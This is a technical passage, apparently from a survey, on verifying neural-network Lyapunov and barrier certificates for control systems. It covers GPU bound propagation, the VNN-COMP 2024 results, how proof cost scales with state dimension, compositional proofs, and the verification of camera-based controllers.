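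In a deeper network, combining the lines layer by layer gives a single linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the output. This function reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient is at its highest. Computing one such bound takes little compute even for large n.

The barrier condition is harder to bound than the output of B because it contains the slope of B multiplied by the equations of motion. The slope of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries depend on x. Vertovec and colleagues bound these products with the McCormick relaxation, an old optimisation technique. For example, if a and b are both at least 1, then (a − 1)(b − 1) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ a + b − 1, where the right-hand side is linear in a and b. For a = b = 2, this bound is 3, while the true product is 4.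 They apply the relaxation layer by layer, then once more to the product of the slope and the equations of motion, replacing the equations of motion with a linear approximation that has a guaranteed limit on its error. The result is again a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the barrier condition.

### Splitting the region

In the example, the bound of −0.5 neither proves nor refutes the condition, so a branch-and-bound verifier splits the range at x = 0. For x between −2 and 0, q is always zero and p is at least zero, so the output is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 2, both neurons are active and the output is exactly 1.5. The condition holds on both halves, so the proof is complete. Splitting helps because lines fit a curve more closely over a shorter range and because some neurons become stable.

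In general, the verifier computes bounds for every region on its list. It removes the regions that pass, stops if a region certainly contains a violation, and splits the rest. Vertovec and colleagues use simplices (triangles for two variables, tetrahedra for three) instead of boxes. A linear function on an n-dimensional simplex is smallest at one of the n + 1 corners, so evaluating it at the corners gives its minimum. The method splits an undecided simplex along its longest edge. In their plots, the mesh stays coarse over most of the state space and becomes fine where B or the barrier condition is close to zero. Simplices have a drawback in high dimensions, because the usual way to cut an n-dimensional box produces n! of them, which is 24 for four variables and 3.6 million for ten, before any refinement.

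Graphics processors suit this method because each region requires the same sequence of matrix multiplications on different numbers and can be processed independently of the others. The verifier can therefore send thousands of regions to the processor in one batch.

Earlier work mostly used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers such as dReal. An SMT solver searches for a state that violates the desired condition, and if it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. dReal also splits the state space into boxes, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) notes that it uses no information about slopes and runs only on CPUs. Its bound on a box resembles the first bound in the example, which gave −1.5.

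### The same networks, checked twice

Vertovec and colleagues ran their own verifier and dReal on the same trained networks. The time per region in the table is the total time divided by the number of regions.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions | Bound propagation | Time per region | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 1.2 ms | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1.6 ms | 1,820 s |
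| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | 1.0 ms | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | 15.8 ms | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | 1.3 ms | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | 0.7 ms | not applicable |

On the two problems that both tools solved, bound propagation was 383 and 312 times faster than dReal. It ran on a consumer graphics card from 2016, so current hardware would shorten the times further. The comparison is limited, though, because dReal is a general-purpose solver. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their method with the specialised verifiers for ReLU networks, because all their networks use the smooth activation function tanh.

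The speed-up was meant to allow larger networks, but the state dimensions stay small. According to the appendix, four of the six benchmarks have two state variables, one has three, and one has four. The four-variable benchmark is a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, and is presumably the last row of the table. The dReal comparison is missing for two benchmarks, which seem to be the two with a control input, the cart-pole and one of the two-variable systems.

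The total time is the number of regions multiplied by the time per region. The largest network has about 66,000 parameters, 15 times as many as the networks with two layers of 64. Each of its regions took roughly ten to fifteen times as long, but it needed only 9,142 regions. The last row has the shortest time per region and by far the most regions. So in these results, a larger network mainly increases the time per region, while the number of regions seems to depend mostly on the state dimension.

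Faster verifiers help even when n stays the same. They make it practical to verify larger networks, which can represent larger safe sets. Vertovec and colleagues report that a large network gave them a larger invariant set on one standard benchmark than an earlier ReLU method found. Speed also helps the training loop from the previous section, which calls the verifier after every round of retraining. Cutting each call from 635 seconds to 1.66 seconds would reduce the time for a hundred calls from almost 18 hours to less than three minutes.

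### The 2024 competition

An annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2024 results. Eight teams ran their tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

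The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses gradient ascent to optimize the lines that bound each neuron's output. It scored highest on all twelve main-track benchmarks, for a total of 1,200 points. Brix and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on this design. The runner-up, PyRAT, scored 1,001 points without a graphics processor, so the hardware explains only part of α,β-CROWN's success.

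One set of problems in the competition goes back to the 2017 work on Reluplex. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2024 the limit was 116 seconds per query. A query that once took a day and now finishes within that limit is more than 700 times faster, but the networks still have only five inputs.

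Other networks in the competition had far more inputs than any robot has state variables. One image classifier takes 150,528 input values and has 138 million parameters. Verifiers can handle some problems of this kind because the question is narrow. In a typical benchmark, the verifier has to show that one image's label stays the same if each of its 3,072 pixel values changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The permitted images form a box that covers less than 10^-6,400 of the space of all possible images. In a box that small, most neurons are usually stable, so the verifier can split on the few unstable neurons instead of the inputs. A safety certificate has to hold across the whole region it covers, so success with large images doesn't carry over.

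In the benchmark closest to safety proofs, teams had to verify the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a plane, with a small network as its controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. The two models have only 210 and 406 parameters. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include this benchmark in the main track, so it went to the extended track. Each query covered only a random box, half as wide as the full region along each axis for one model and 0.3 times as wide for the other, with time limits of 100 and 200 seconds. The overview lists eight inputs, so a box 0.3 times as wide along each axis covers about 1/15,000 of the region. Running 15,000 such queries at 200 seconds each would take about 35 days on one machine.

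The competition also showed that verifiers can be unsound. The α,β-CROWN team found that another tool, Marabou, could give wrong answers on one benchmark because the optimisation package it used sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when there was one. Rounding can also cause errors, since fast verifiers usually compute with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. PyRAT is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding, which a strict proof requires. This adds some computation per region but no extra regions unless the margins are tiny.

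### The exchange rate between speed and dimension

If each added state variable multiplies proof time by k, a verifier that is s times faster can handle log s / log k more variables in the same time. A 383-fold speed-up adds about 2.6 variables if k is 10, and about 8.6 if k is 2.

The table applies this formula to several values of k. The last two columns start from the 2,147 seconds for the hardest benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, assuming that benchmark has four variables.

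| Growth per variable (k) | Variables gained from a 383-fold speed-up | Time for 6 variables | Time for 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 2.4 hours | 38 hours |
| 5 | 3.7 | 15 hours | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 days | 68 years |
| 26 | 1.8 | 17 days | 21,000 years |

The value of 26 is a rough estimate from their results. The two benchmarks with control inputs presumably needed 4,608 regions for two variables and 3,026,098 for four, a ratio of 657, so each added variable multiplied the number of regions by about 26. The factor is 19 if calculated from running times. Both figures come from only two systems that differ in much more than their dimension, so k for a typical system could easily be 5 or 50. For comparison, a uniform grid with 100 points per axis has k = 100.

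If k is near 26, faster hardware alone won't help much, because a graphics processor with 100 times the throughput would let verifiers handle only 1.4 more variables. Faster hardware would help much more at k = 2, but verifying a walking robot with 36 variables would still take about 290,000 years at the speed of the 2016 card.

### Better bounds change k itself

In the formula, a speed-up is a fixed factor, which is right for a faster processor. But a tighter bound also lets the verifier use larger regions, and this advantage grows with n.

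Wei and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the number of boxes that branch and bound needs when it uses only the function's value at the centre of each box and a Lipschitz constant K. On an n-dimensional unit cube, the limit is proportional to (√n · K/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the required precision. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, this expression equals 200 for two variables, 160,000 for four and 216 million for six. The growth per variable, k, is 28 between two and four variables and 37 between four and six, so k isn't constant here. It rises because the corners of a box get further from its centre as n increases.

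Their verifier can also use the slope at the centre of the box, together with a limit H on the curvature. The possible error is then proportional to the square of the box's size, so it shrinks much faster as the boxes get smaller. Suppose a condition holds everywhere with a margin of 0.1, and K and H are both 1. Using the slope raises the largest distance allowed between a box's centre and its corners from 0.1 to √0.1, or about 0.32. The boxes can then be about 3.2 times as wide in every variable, which divides k by about 3.2 and the number of boxes by 10 for two variables, 1,000 for six and 100,000 for ten.

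Some of the 383-fold speed-up over dReal presumably has the same cause, since linear bound propagation also uses information about slopes. That part would grow with n, so the exchange rate may underestimate the speed-up in higher dimensions. The rest comes from the graphics processor and would not depend on n.

Other verifiers for ReLU networks avoid loose bounds on the network. Hyperlyve, by Yarbrough and colleagues, lists all the linear pieces of a Lyapunov function and checks them in parallel. The slope is constant on each piece, so only the equations of motion need bounding there. In one example with two state variables, a network with eight neurons had 16 pieces, and ten of them violated a condition. Eight lines can divide a plane into up to 37 regions, but only 16 if they all pass through the same point, so it helps when the pieces all meet at the resting point.

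Yarbrough and colleagues report that their method lists the network's pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. If the whole proof sped up by the same factor, it could handle 2.2 more variables at k = 10 and 1.5 more at k = 26. They add that complete branch and bound often takes too much computation to be practical for complex, higher-dimensional systems, which is why they split the problem along the network's pieces.

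Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check even fewer pieces. For a system with a fixed controller, they prove that the states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant set if and only if the motion never points outward on any linear piece that contains part of the edge, where B = 0. Their algorithm finds one such piece, then moves to its neighbours until it has covered the whole edge. This avoids a step in an earlier exact method, which also had to check combinations of pieces that meet at the edge. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of pieces. As with sampling near the boundary, though, checking only the edge reduces the work by only about as much as removing one variable would.

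### Training a controller that is easy to verify

Two controllers can behave almost identically and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use this by running bound propagation inside the training loop:

1. Start with a box of initial states.
2. Use bound propagation to compute a box that contains every possible next state, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
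3. Calculate a loss from the boxes. It rises with their distance from the goal, their overlap with obstacles and their volume.
4. Adjust the controller's weights to reduce the loss. This works because the bounds are themselves differentiable functions of the weights.

In a test on a simulated vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, a weight of 4 on the volume term gave much tighter boxes than a weight of 0.05, though sampled trajectories looked nearly the same. The loose bounds therefore came from the particular network weights, and training could remove much of the looseness with little change in behaviour.

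Another term in the loss rewards boxes that stop moving. In one run, the box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, so the step 22 box is an invariant set and the guarantee has no time limit.

The largest test used a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The controller sets the acceleration along each axis directly, so the model has no orientation and its equations are almost linear. The trained controller's computed boxes reached the goal in 20 steps and avoided both obstacles, without any splitting of the initial box.

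For this initial box the verifier needed a single region in six dimensions, as if k were 1. But the box is only one unit wide in each variable. Covering positions over 10 units and velocities between −2 and 2 would take 10³ × 4³ = 64,000 such boxes, and the controller would have to pass the test on all of them. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest training separate policies for different sets of initial states if one policy fails on some of them. This would help with difficult regions but wouldn't reduce the number of boxes.

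Training of this kind lowers k if it lets the verifier use wider boxes. If the boxes that pass become twice as wide in every variable, k halves and the number of boxes falls by a factor of 2ⁿ. A smaller network mostly reduces the time to verify each box, which changes only C.

Wei and colleagues design their network architecture to make proofs easier. They limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer, which also limits how sharply the whole function can bend. With tanh neurons and an overall Lipschitz constant of 1, the curvature is at most 0.77 times one less than the number of layers, or about 1.5 for three layers and 3.1 for five. For ordinary networks with random weights, the curvature bounds grew much faster with depth. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted networks can represent fewer functions.

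They also note that a Lyapunov function stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so one can always meet a limit on its slope. Scaling alone doesn't make the proof easier, because dividing the function by ten divides both its slope and its margin by ten, and the number of boxes depends on the ratio between them. Any gain from limiting the slope therefore has to come from a smoother shape.

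Training can make the network smoother, but it can't change how nonlinear the equations of motion are. Disturbances make verification harder because the Lyapunov function must decrease even under the worst disturbance at each state, which uses up part of the margin. The safe set can also have sharp edges, and a smooth certificate must then leave out some states near them. Training for easier proofs may therefore shrink the region they cover.

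### How to measure k

Measuring k properly requires a family of systems that differ only in size, such as a chain of pendulums joined by springs, in which each pendulum adds two state variables. The benchmarks of Vertovec and colleagues weren't designed to measure k, and comparing a cart-pole with an unrelated two-variable system is a poor way to do it. Researchers would instead train certificates for chains with two, four, six and eight variables, using the same recipe, and count the regions that the verifier needs. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the count against n gives k. Region counts are a better measure than running times, which also depend on the hardware and the size of the network.

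The measured k depends on the choice of family. If the parts don't influence one another, a verifier that detects this can check them separately, and k will look close to 1. Variables that don't affect safety can also distort k in either direction. Most of the ten variables of the quadrotor under a ceiling don't affect whether it hits the ceiling, and a verifier that splits the variable responsible for the largest error will rarely split those. One that always splits the longest edge will cut them as finely as the others and give a much larger k for the same system.

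The proved regions must also be comparable in size. A certificate for a small ellipsoid around hover may need very few regions for any n, because the equations are almost linear there. Each result should therefore state how much of each variable's range the proof covers, rather than a percentage of the total volume.

The experiment would be informative even with eight variables. A two-variable system needs 4,608 regions. If each added variable multiplies that number by k, an eight-variable system would need 72 million regions for k = 5 and about 1.4 trillion for k = 26. At 0.7 milliseconds per region on the 2016 graphics card, the first proof would take about 14 hours and the second about 32 years.

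## Breaking a large system into small ones

If each extra variable multiplies the number of regions a verifier must check by k, a system with N parts of m variables each takes k^(Nm) regions. Checking the parts one at a time would take N · k^m. For ten parts with two variables each and k = 10, checking them separately takes 1,000 regions instead of 100 billion billion. At k = 26, the rough estimate from the previous section, it takes 6,760 instead of about 2 × 10^28.

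The parts of a real system usually influence one another, so some checks have to cover two parts at once. If each of the ten parts is influenced by one neighbour, ten checks over four variables each take 100,000 regions in total at k = 10, which is still easy. The sampling bound from "The curse of dimensionality" doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a function without this structure. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) treats compositional methods as one of the three main approaches to proofs from data. However, a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own.

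### Stable parts in a ring

Take N variables in a ring, where each changes at the rate

x_i' = −x_i + a · x_(i+1),

and the last variable has the first as its neighbour. Without the second term, every variable would decay to zero on its own. For positive a, the ring is stable exactly when a is below 1, whatever N is. To see why, look at the variable furthest from zero and suppose its value is M > 0. Its neighbour is at most M, so the variable changes at a rate of at most −M + aM, which is negative if a < 1. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the largest deviation keeps shrinking. If a ≥ 1, start with every variable at 1. Each then changes at the rate a − 1, which isn't negative, so the ring never settles at zero.

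This proof involves only one variable and its neighbour, so it takes no longer for a million variables than for three. The small-gain condition generalises this proof. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify what it receives from a neighbour. In the ring, if x_(i+1) stays between −1 and 1, x_i ends up between −|a| and |a|, so the gain is |a|. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around every closed loop to be below 1, so that a disturbance gets weaker each time it goes round. For the ring, this means |a| < 1.

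Without a loop, the system is stable for any coupling strength a. If we cut the ring open so that the last variable depends on no neighbour, that variable decays by itself, then the one before it does, and so on. But a stable chain can still be unsafe. With 20 variables and a = 1.5, a steady push that holds the last variable at 1 moves the first to 1.5^19, or about 2,200.

Gains also carry no sign information. With N = 2 and a = −1.5, each variable is stable alone, but the ring is unstable because the difference x_1 − x_2 grows at half its size per unit of time. With N = 3 and the same a, the ring is stable, because a disturbance returns with the opposite sign after going around the ring and counteracts itself. Both rings fail the small-gain test, since 1.5 exceeds 1. For negative a and odd N, the true limit on |a| is 1/cos(π/N), which is 2 for three variables, 1.24 for five and 1.0005 for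 101. In this example, the test is therefore very conservative for small odd N and almost exact for large N.

The three-variable ring does have a simple certificate, V = x_1² + x_2² + x_3². For a = −1.5, its rate of change is −2V − 3(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1). Since (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)² is never negative, the sum in brackets is at least −V/2, so V falls at a rate of at least V/2. Although V is a sum of three functions of one variable each, proving that it falls requires all three variables at once, so a certificate that can be written in parts can't always be checked in parts.

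### Small networks for large systems

Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, calls a Lyapunov function compositional if it is a sum of functions, one for each part of the system. He proves that a neural network can approximate such a function to within ε using on the order of n^(d+1)/ε^d neurons, where n is the number of variables in the system and d is the number in its largest part. Without this structure, and assuming only bounded slopes, the number is on the order of 1/εⁿ. For n = 20, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the compositional structure reduces the number of neurons from 10^20 to 800,000. The number still grows exponentially with d. Sergey Dashkovskiy, Hiroshi Ito and Fabian Wirth published a theorem in 2011 that a compositional function exists if the system satisfies a form of the small-gain condition.

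The designer doesn't have to know the parts in advance, only an upper limit on d. Grüne's network starts with a layer that can learn a linear change of coordinates, so training can find parts that aren't apparent in the original variables. He tested this on a ten-variable system made of five stable pairs with four weak quadratic couplings, after applying a random change of coordinates to hide the pairs. The network had 2,671 parameters and trained in 266 seconds on a laptop.

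A common training objective requires V to fall at exactly the rate |x|². This failed on a two-variable system even though the system has a compositional Lyapunov function, probably because the function that falls at exactly this rate is not a sum over the parts. Requiring V to fall at least this fast solved the problem.

In the ten-variable test, squared violations of the conditions were below 10⁻⁶ at the 400,000 random training points. Grüne stresses that his functions are approximations and that it is unclear how to verify them rigorously. Grid checks might work in low dimensions, but high dimensions need new methods. In a preliminary version of the theorem, *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (2020), he claims only to avoid the curse "at least in terms of storage requirement". The theorem shows that a small enough network exists, but not that training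 will find it or that a verifier can check it with little computation.

### Twenty variables, verified in parts

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, did verify a system of this kind. It consists of ten oscillators with two variables each. Every oscillator is influenced by a few others, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1. The method has four steps:

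1. Train a Lyapunov function V_i for each oscillator as if the others didn't exist.
2. Choose a level for each V_i. The candidate safe set contains the states in which every oscillator is below its level.
3. For each pair that interacts, use the SMT solver dReal to bound how fast the neighbour can push V_i up while both are below their levels.
4. For each oscillator, verify that near its level V_i falls faster by itself than all its neighbours together can push it up.

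If the last step succeeds, no oscillator can be the first to leave, so the whole system stays in the set. No check involves more than four variables. Liu and colleagues then repeat the argument with lower levels, and near the resting point they use a separate argument based on quadratic functions. This gives a formal proof for a system with 20 variables, which they describe as beyond the solvers and optimisation methods that treat the system as a whole.

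The proof covers a much smaller region than the separate proofs for the ten oscillators. In the network with fewer connections, Liu and colleagues had to scale the levels down to between 0.27 and 0.33 of their original values, depending on the size of the neural networks. With more connections, the factor fell to between 0.21 and 0.23 for two of the three neural network designs, and the third, with two layers of 20 neurons, failed. If the area of each oscillator's set shrinks in proportion to its level, as it does for a quadratic function, a factor of 0.33 leaves about 1/65,000 of the volume in 20 dimensions. Some of this loss may come from the system itself rather than the proof method, since coupling can shrink the set of states from which the system returns to rest.

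Part of the restriction comes from the method. The bounds that Liu and colleagues use near the resting point would prove the ring stable only for |a| < 2/3, although it is stable for every |a| < 1. They note that these bounds can be improved.

The successful runs took between 5 and 13 hours on a 32-core machine, and most of that time went into repeating the checks to find the largest levels that pass. Verifying a single isolated network took between one minute and about half an hour. The oscillators have no control input, so the proof is about a given system, not a learned controller. Liu and colleagues leave controller design to future work.

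### One certificate for any number of vehicles

If the parts are alike, one proof might cover all of them. In *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V_i for each part. They require V_i to fall at a rate proportional to itself whenever it is at least a certain fraction, below 1, of the largest V_j among the part's neighbours. In the ring, V_i = |x_i| satisfies this condition for any fraction between |a| and 1.

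Because the condition involves only neighbours, a certificate for a small network can carry over to a larger one. Zhang and colleagues show this for a line of trucks that should spread out evenly. A truck in the middle of a line of 100 has the same kind of neighbours as one in the middle of a line of five, so it can use the same controller and the same V_i, while the first and last trucks keep their own. If the conditions hold for five trucks, they hold for any longer line without further proof.

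They trained on five trucks and tested on 100, then trained on four drones moving in a vertical plane and tested on 100. In the large tests, their method's tracking errors were up to 75 per cent lower than those of the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. But they trained on a finite number of samples and didn't verify the conditions, and they call the learned functions candidates. The theorem that extends the certificate to 100 trucks therefore relies on an unproved premise.

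| Work | System | Parts and variables | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grüne | Artificial system with hidden parts | 5 × 2 = 10 | Tested at sampled points |
| Liu and colleagues | Coupled oscillators | 10 × 2 = 20 | Formally verified with dReal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trucks | Trained on 5 × 3 = 15, used on 100 × 3 = 300 | Tested only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Drones in a plane | Trained on 4, used on 100, with 8 variables listed for each | Tested only |

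(The paper gives a total of 24 variables for the four drones, which matches the six that describe the motion of a drone in a plane.)

Verifying the truck certificate may be feasible. A middle truck's condition covers three trucks and has seven variables: the three speeds, the two gaps between the trucks, and the gaps ahead of and behind the group. At 0.7 milliseconds per region, verification would take about two hours for k = 10 and about two months for k = 26, and the result would hold for lines of any length. A drone inside the grid has four neighbours, so its condition covers five drones and about 30 variables, more than the whole system of Liu and colleagues. Bounding each neighbour's influence separately, as they do, would reduce this to pairs of drones but make the test more conservative.

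The work of verification therefore depends on the number of neighbours as well as the size of each part. A hundred vehicles in a line can be easier to verify than five vehicles that all influence one another.

### Exact decomposition of reachable sets

A single machine can sometimes be split too, even if the resulting parts share variables. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) does this for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. One example is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is its position, x and y, and its heading. The rates of change of x and y each depend only on the heading, so the car splits into one part with x and the heading and another with y and the heading. Both parts also share the steering command.

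Suppose the car has to avoid a square obstacle. At any moment, it is clear of the square if it is clear in the x direction or in the y direction. If steering can make either part clear, the same steering makes the whole car clear. So the states from which the car can't avoid being in the obstacle at a given moment are exactly those from which neither part can avoid it. Chen and colleagues computed a two-dimensional set for each part on a grid and combined the two sets. With 251 grid points per axis, this took about 30 seconds, compared with about 80 minutes for the direct calculation in three dimensions.

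The method fails if the same command has to satisfy a requirement in each part. Suppose the car is driving diagonally into the corner of a room. Turning left would avoid one wall and turning right would avoid the other, but no command avoids both. Each part, examined separately, can avoid its own wall, so combining the results would wrongly label the state safe. The problem disappears if the parts have separate controls.

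Chen and colleagues applied the method to a six-variable model of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They split it into two parts with four variables each, which share the tilt and the rate of tilt, and computed the states from which the quadrotor can't avoid a box. They also split a ten-variable quadrotor model into parts of four, four and two variables, with no shared variables or controls, and computed the states from which it can reach a target region within one second despite wind. With 100 points per axis, these three grids would have about 200 million points in total, instead of 10^20 for the full system. In both cases, splitting the system adds no error beyond that of the low-dimensional grids.

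The split into separate parts holds for a model of a quadrotor near hover, in which sideways acceleration depends on tilt but not on thrust. On a real quadrotor, more thrust at the same tilt also increases sideways acceleration. A proof would have to treat this difference as a disturbance, which grows as the quadrotor manoeuvres faster.

Another problem is that the decomposition finds the states from which a collision is unavoidable at one particular moment, while safety requires finding all the states from which a collision is unavoidable by the horizon, even if its timing can vary. Chen and colleagues combine the sets for all moments and state that this gives the correct result as long as none of the sets is empty, but that condition isn't sufficient. Suppose trains approach a blocked section 0.1 units long on two tracks. On the first track, they run at a fixed speed of 1, which ensures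 that none of the sets is empty. On the second, the driver can choose any speed between 1 and 2. A train on the second track, one unit from the blockage, will certainly reach it, but there is no single moment at which every choice of speed puts the train there. The combined sets therefore leave this state out and count it as safe. Chen and colleagues report no additional error for their car example, but a proof for another system would need a separate argument that combining the sets misses no unsafe states.

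### Contracts and subtasks

Engineers who design software and circuits often divide a proof with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states that a part will satisfy a guarantee as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption. For ten trucks in a line, the contract could say that no truck ever brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. Suppose a truck drives at speed v, the truck ahead drives at speed u, and the gap between them is s. The following truck is safe if it keeps

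s + (u² − v²)/16 ≥ 0.

If a truck brakes fully while the truck ahead brakes at b, the left-hand side changes at the rate u(1 − b/8), which isn't negative as long as b is at most 8. Full braking therefore preserves the safety margin. The ten trucks have 19 variables in total, ten speeds and nine gaps, but the proof needs only three at a time and applies to each pair of neighbouring trucks in turn. It does assume that the truck ahead never brakes harder than 8. If the first truck hits a stationary obstacle, it stops much more abruptly than that, and the guarantee for the truck behind it no longer holds.

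The trucks are easy because the influence runs only from front to back. In the ring, every variable depends on the next, so the contracts are circular. Under each contract, x_i stays between −1 and 1 if the next variable does. This circular reasoning is still valid for |a| < 1 because no variable can be the first to leave. When x_i reaches 1, the next variable is still within its limits, so x_i moves back. For |a| ≥ 1, no separate limits work, even if they differ between variables. Each limit would have to be more than |a| times the next, so, going around the ring, the first would have to be larger than itself. The stable ring with N = 3 and a = −1.5 would need a contract about how its variables relate to one another, which again requires checking all three together.

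A proof can also be split over time. A drone's mission, for example, might consist of taking off, flying to a destination and landing. Each subtask has a set of starting states and a set of final states, and a verifier proves that the drone gets safely from any starting state to one of the final states. If the final set of each subtask lies inside the starting set of the next, the whole mission is safe. If the sets are boxes, checking that one lies inside another takes two comparisons per variable. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues used this idea in 2021 for a small self-driving racing car, with a separate controller for each kind of track segment.

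Subtasks help with long horizons. The computed box around the reachable states tends to widen at every step, because it also includes states that the system can't reach. At the start of a new subtask, the verifier can replace this box with the starting set already chosen for that subtask. If the guarantees are probabilistic, the failure probabilities add up: if each of 100 subtasks fails with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent, the mission fails with a probability of at most 10 per cent. Subtasks don't reduce the number of state variables, so each subtask of a robot with 36 variables still needs a proof in 36 dimensions.

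### Which machines come apart

Groups of vehicles are the easiest systems to break up. Drones that keep their distance hardly affect one another's motion, so they are coupled mostly by the requirement not to collide. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, but if the drones are identical, one proof about a pair covers every pair. For two drones moving in a vertical plane, that proof would involve ten variables, because their positions matter only relative to each other.

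However, safety for every pair doesn't imply safety for the group. A drone between two others has the same problem as the car in the corner, because it needs one command that avoids both. One solution is a contract in which each drone reserves enough airspace to stop and no two reservations may overlap. The proof then covers one drone at a time, but the drones have to fly further apart. The extra distance also limits how much the air pushed down by one drone affects another, which the model would otherwise have to include.

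A four-legged robot is much harder to split. A typical one has 12 motorised joints and a trunk that can move and rotate in six ways, which gives 18 positions and 18 velocities, or 36 variables. The natural split is into the trunk, with 12 variables, and four legs with six each. Small-gain methods start from parts that are stable alone, but the trunk can't stay up without the legs. The coupling is also strong, since the legs carry the robot's whole weight, and a force at one foot immediately accelerates the trunk and with it the other three legs. When several feet are on the ground, the legs also push against one another through the trunk.

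The method of Chen and colleagues doesn't fit either. It allows the parts to share the trunk only if the trunk's motion doesn't depend on each leg's own variables, but it does. Even if it didn't, each part would have 18 variables, three times as many as the largest systems on which engineers have deployed grid methods. Each of the four feet can be on the ground or in the air, which also gives 16 combinations with different equations of motion.

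Splitting the system by level of control is more promising than splitting it by leg. Engineers often plan a robot's walking with a 12-variable model that treats the robot as a single rigid body with forces at its feet. Samari and colleagues describe the formal version of this idea, a model with fewer variables and a guaranteed limit on how far it can deviate from the original. A contract could then connect the levels. The leg controllers would guarantee that the feet deliver the planned forces to within some tolerance, and the proof for the trunk would assume the worst error within that tolerance.

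Twelve variables are still too many for a grid, but close to the ten that Yun and colleagues handled with a learned backup policy. The proof for the legs is then the harder half, because it has to cover every trunk motion the plan allows and every surface the robot may step on. The contract also needs an assumption about friction, because if a foot slips, the ground can't supply the planned sideways force, however well the leg's controller works.

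## Verifying controllers that see images

Researchers have verified controllers that read 32 by 32 colour images, although this would be infeasible if the computation grew exponentially with the number of values in the image. Each image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3,072 regions, a number with 925 digits. Verification is feasible because the images a camera can actually take are a tiny part of all possible images, and a few numbers describe that part.

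### A few numbers behind every frame

The frames from the braking car's camera depend on the distance to the vehicle ahead and on environmental factors such as the height of the sun or the amount of rain. The camera is a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ represents the environmental factors. With n state variables and q factors, and if h is reasonably smooth, the frames the camera can produce form a surface of at most n + q dimensions inside the d-dimensional space of all frames, however large d is. A frame with random pixel values would almost certainly be coloured noise, which no camera on a road produces.

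Some state variables, such as a car's speed, don't affect what a single frame shows. When a camera moves through a static scene, its view depends on only six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. A frame from a camera on a four-legged robot's trunk therefore depends on only six of the robot's 36 state variables, unless a leg is in view.

Since nobody has a formula for h, a proof uses a perception surrogate, a neural network g(s, z) that turns the state s and a few latent variables z into a frame. The latent variables represent the environmental factors, and each has a fixed range. Feeding the surrogate's output to the controller π gives one combined network, π(g(s, z)), which maps n + q numbers to a command. Bound propagation works on this network, and the verifier can split the ranges of s and z without splitting those of the pixels. The 3,072 pixel values are an inner layer,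 so they add computation to each region but don't multiply the number of regions.

### From taxiing to braking

Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues applied this idea to a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay on the runway. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. A camera on the wing takes 200 by 360 pixel colour images, which the researchers shrank to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 values. A small network estimates the two state variables from these values, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

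Katz and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN) as their surrogate. It consists of two networks trained against each other: one generates images for a given state, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To make verification easier, they then trained a smaller network of 232,000 parameters to imitate the generator. Its inputs are two state variables and two latent variables, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of 128.

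They divided the states into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values, and the equations of motion then give every cell the aircraft could reach next, which produces a finite map of possible moves. If no chain of moves from a cell leads off the runway, an aircraft starting in that cell will never leave the runway, to the extent that the surrogate is accurate.

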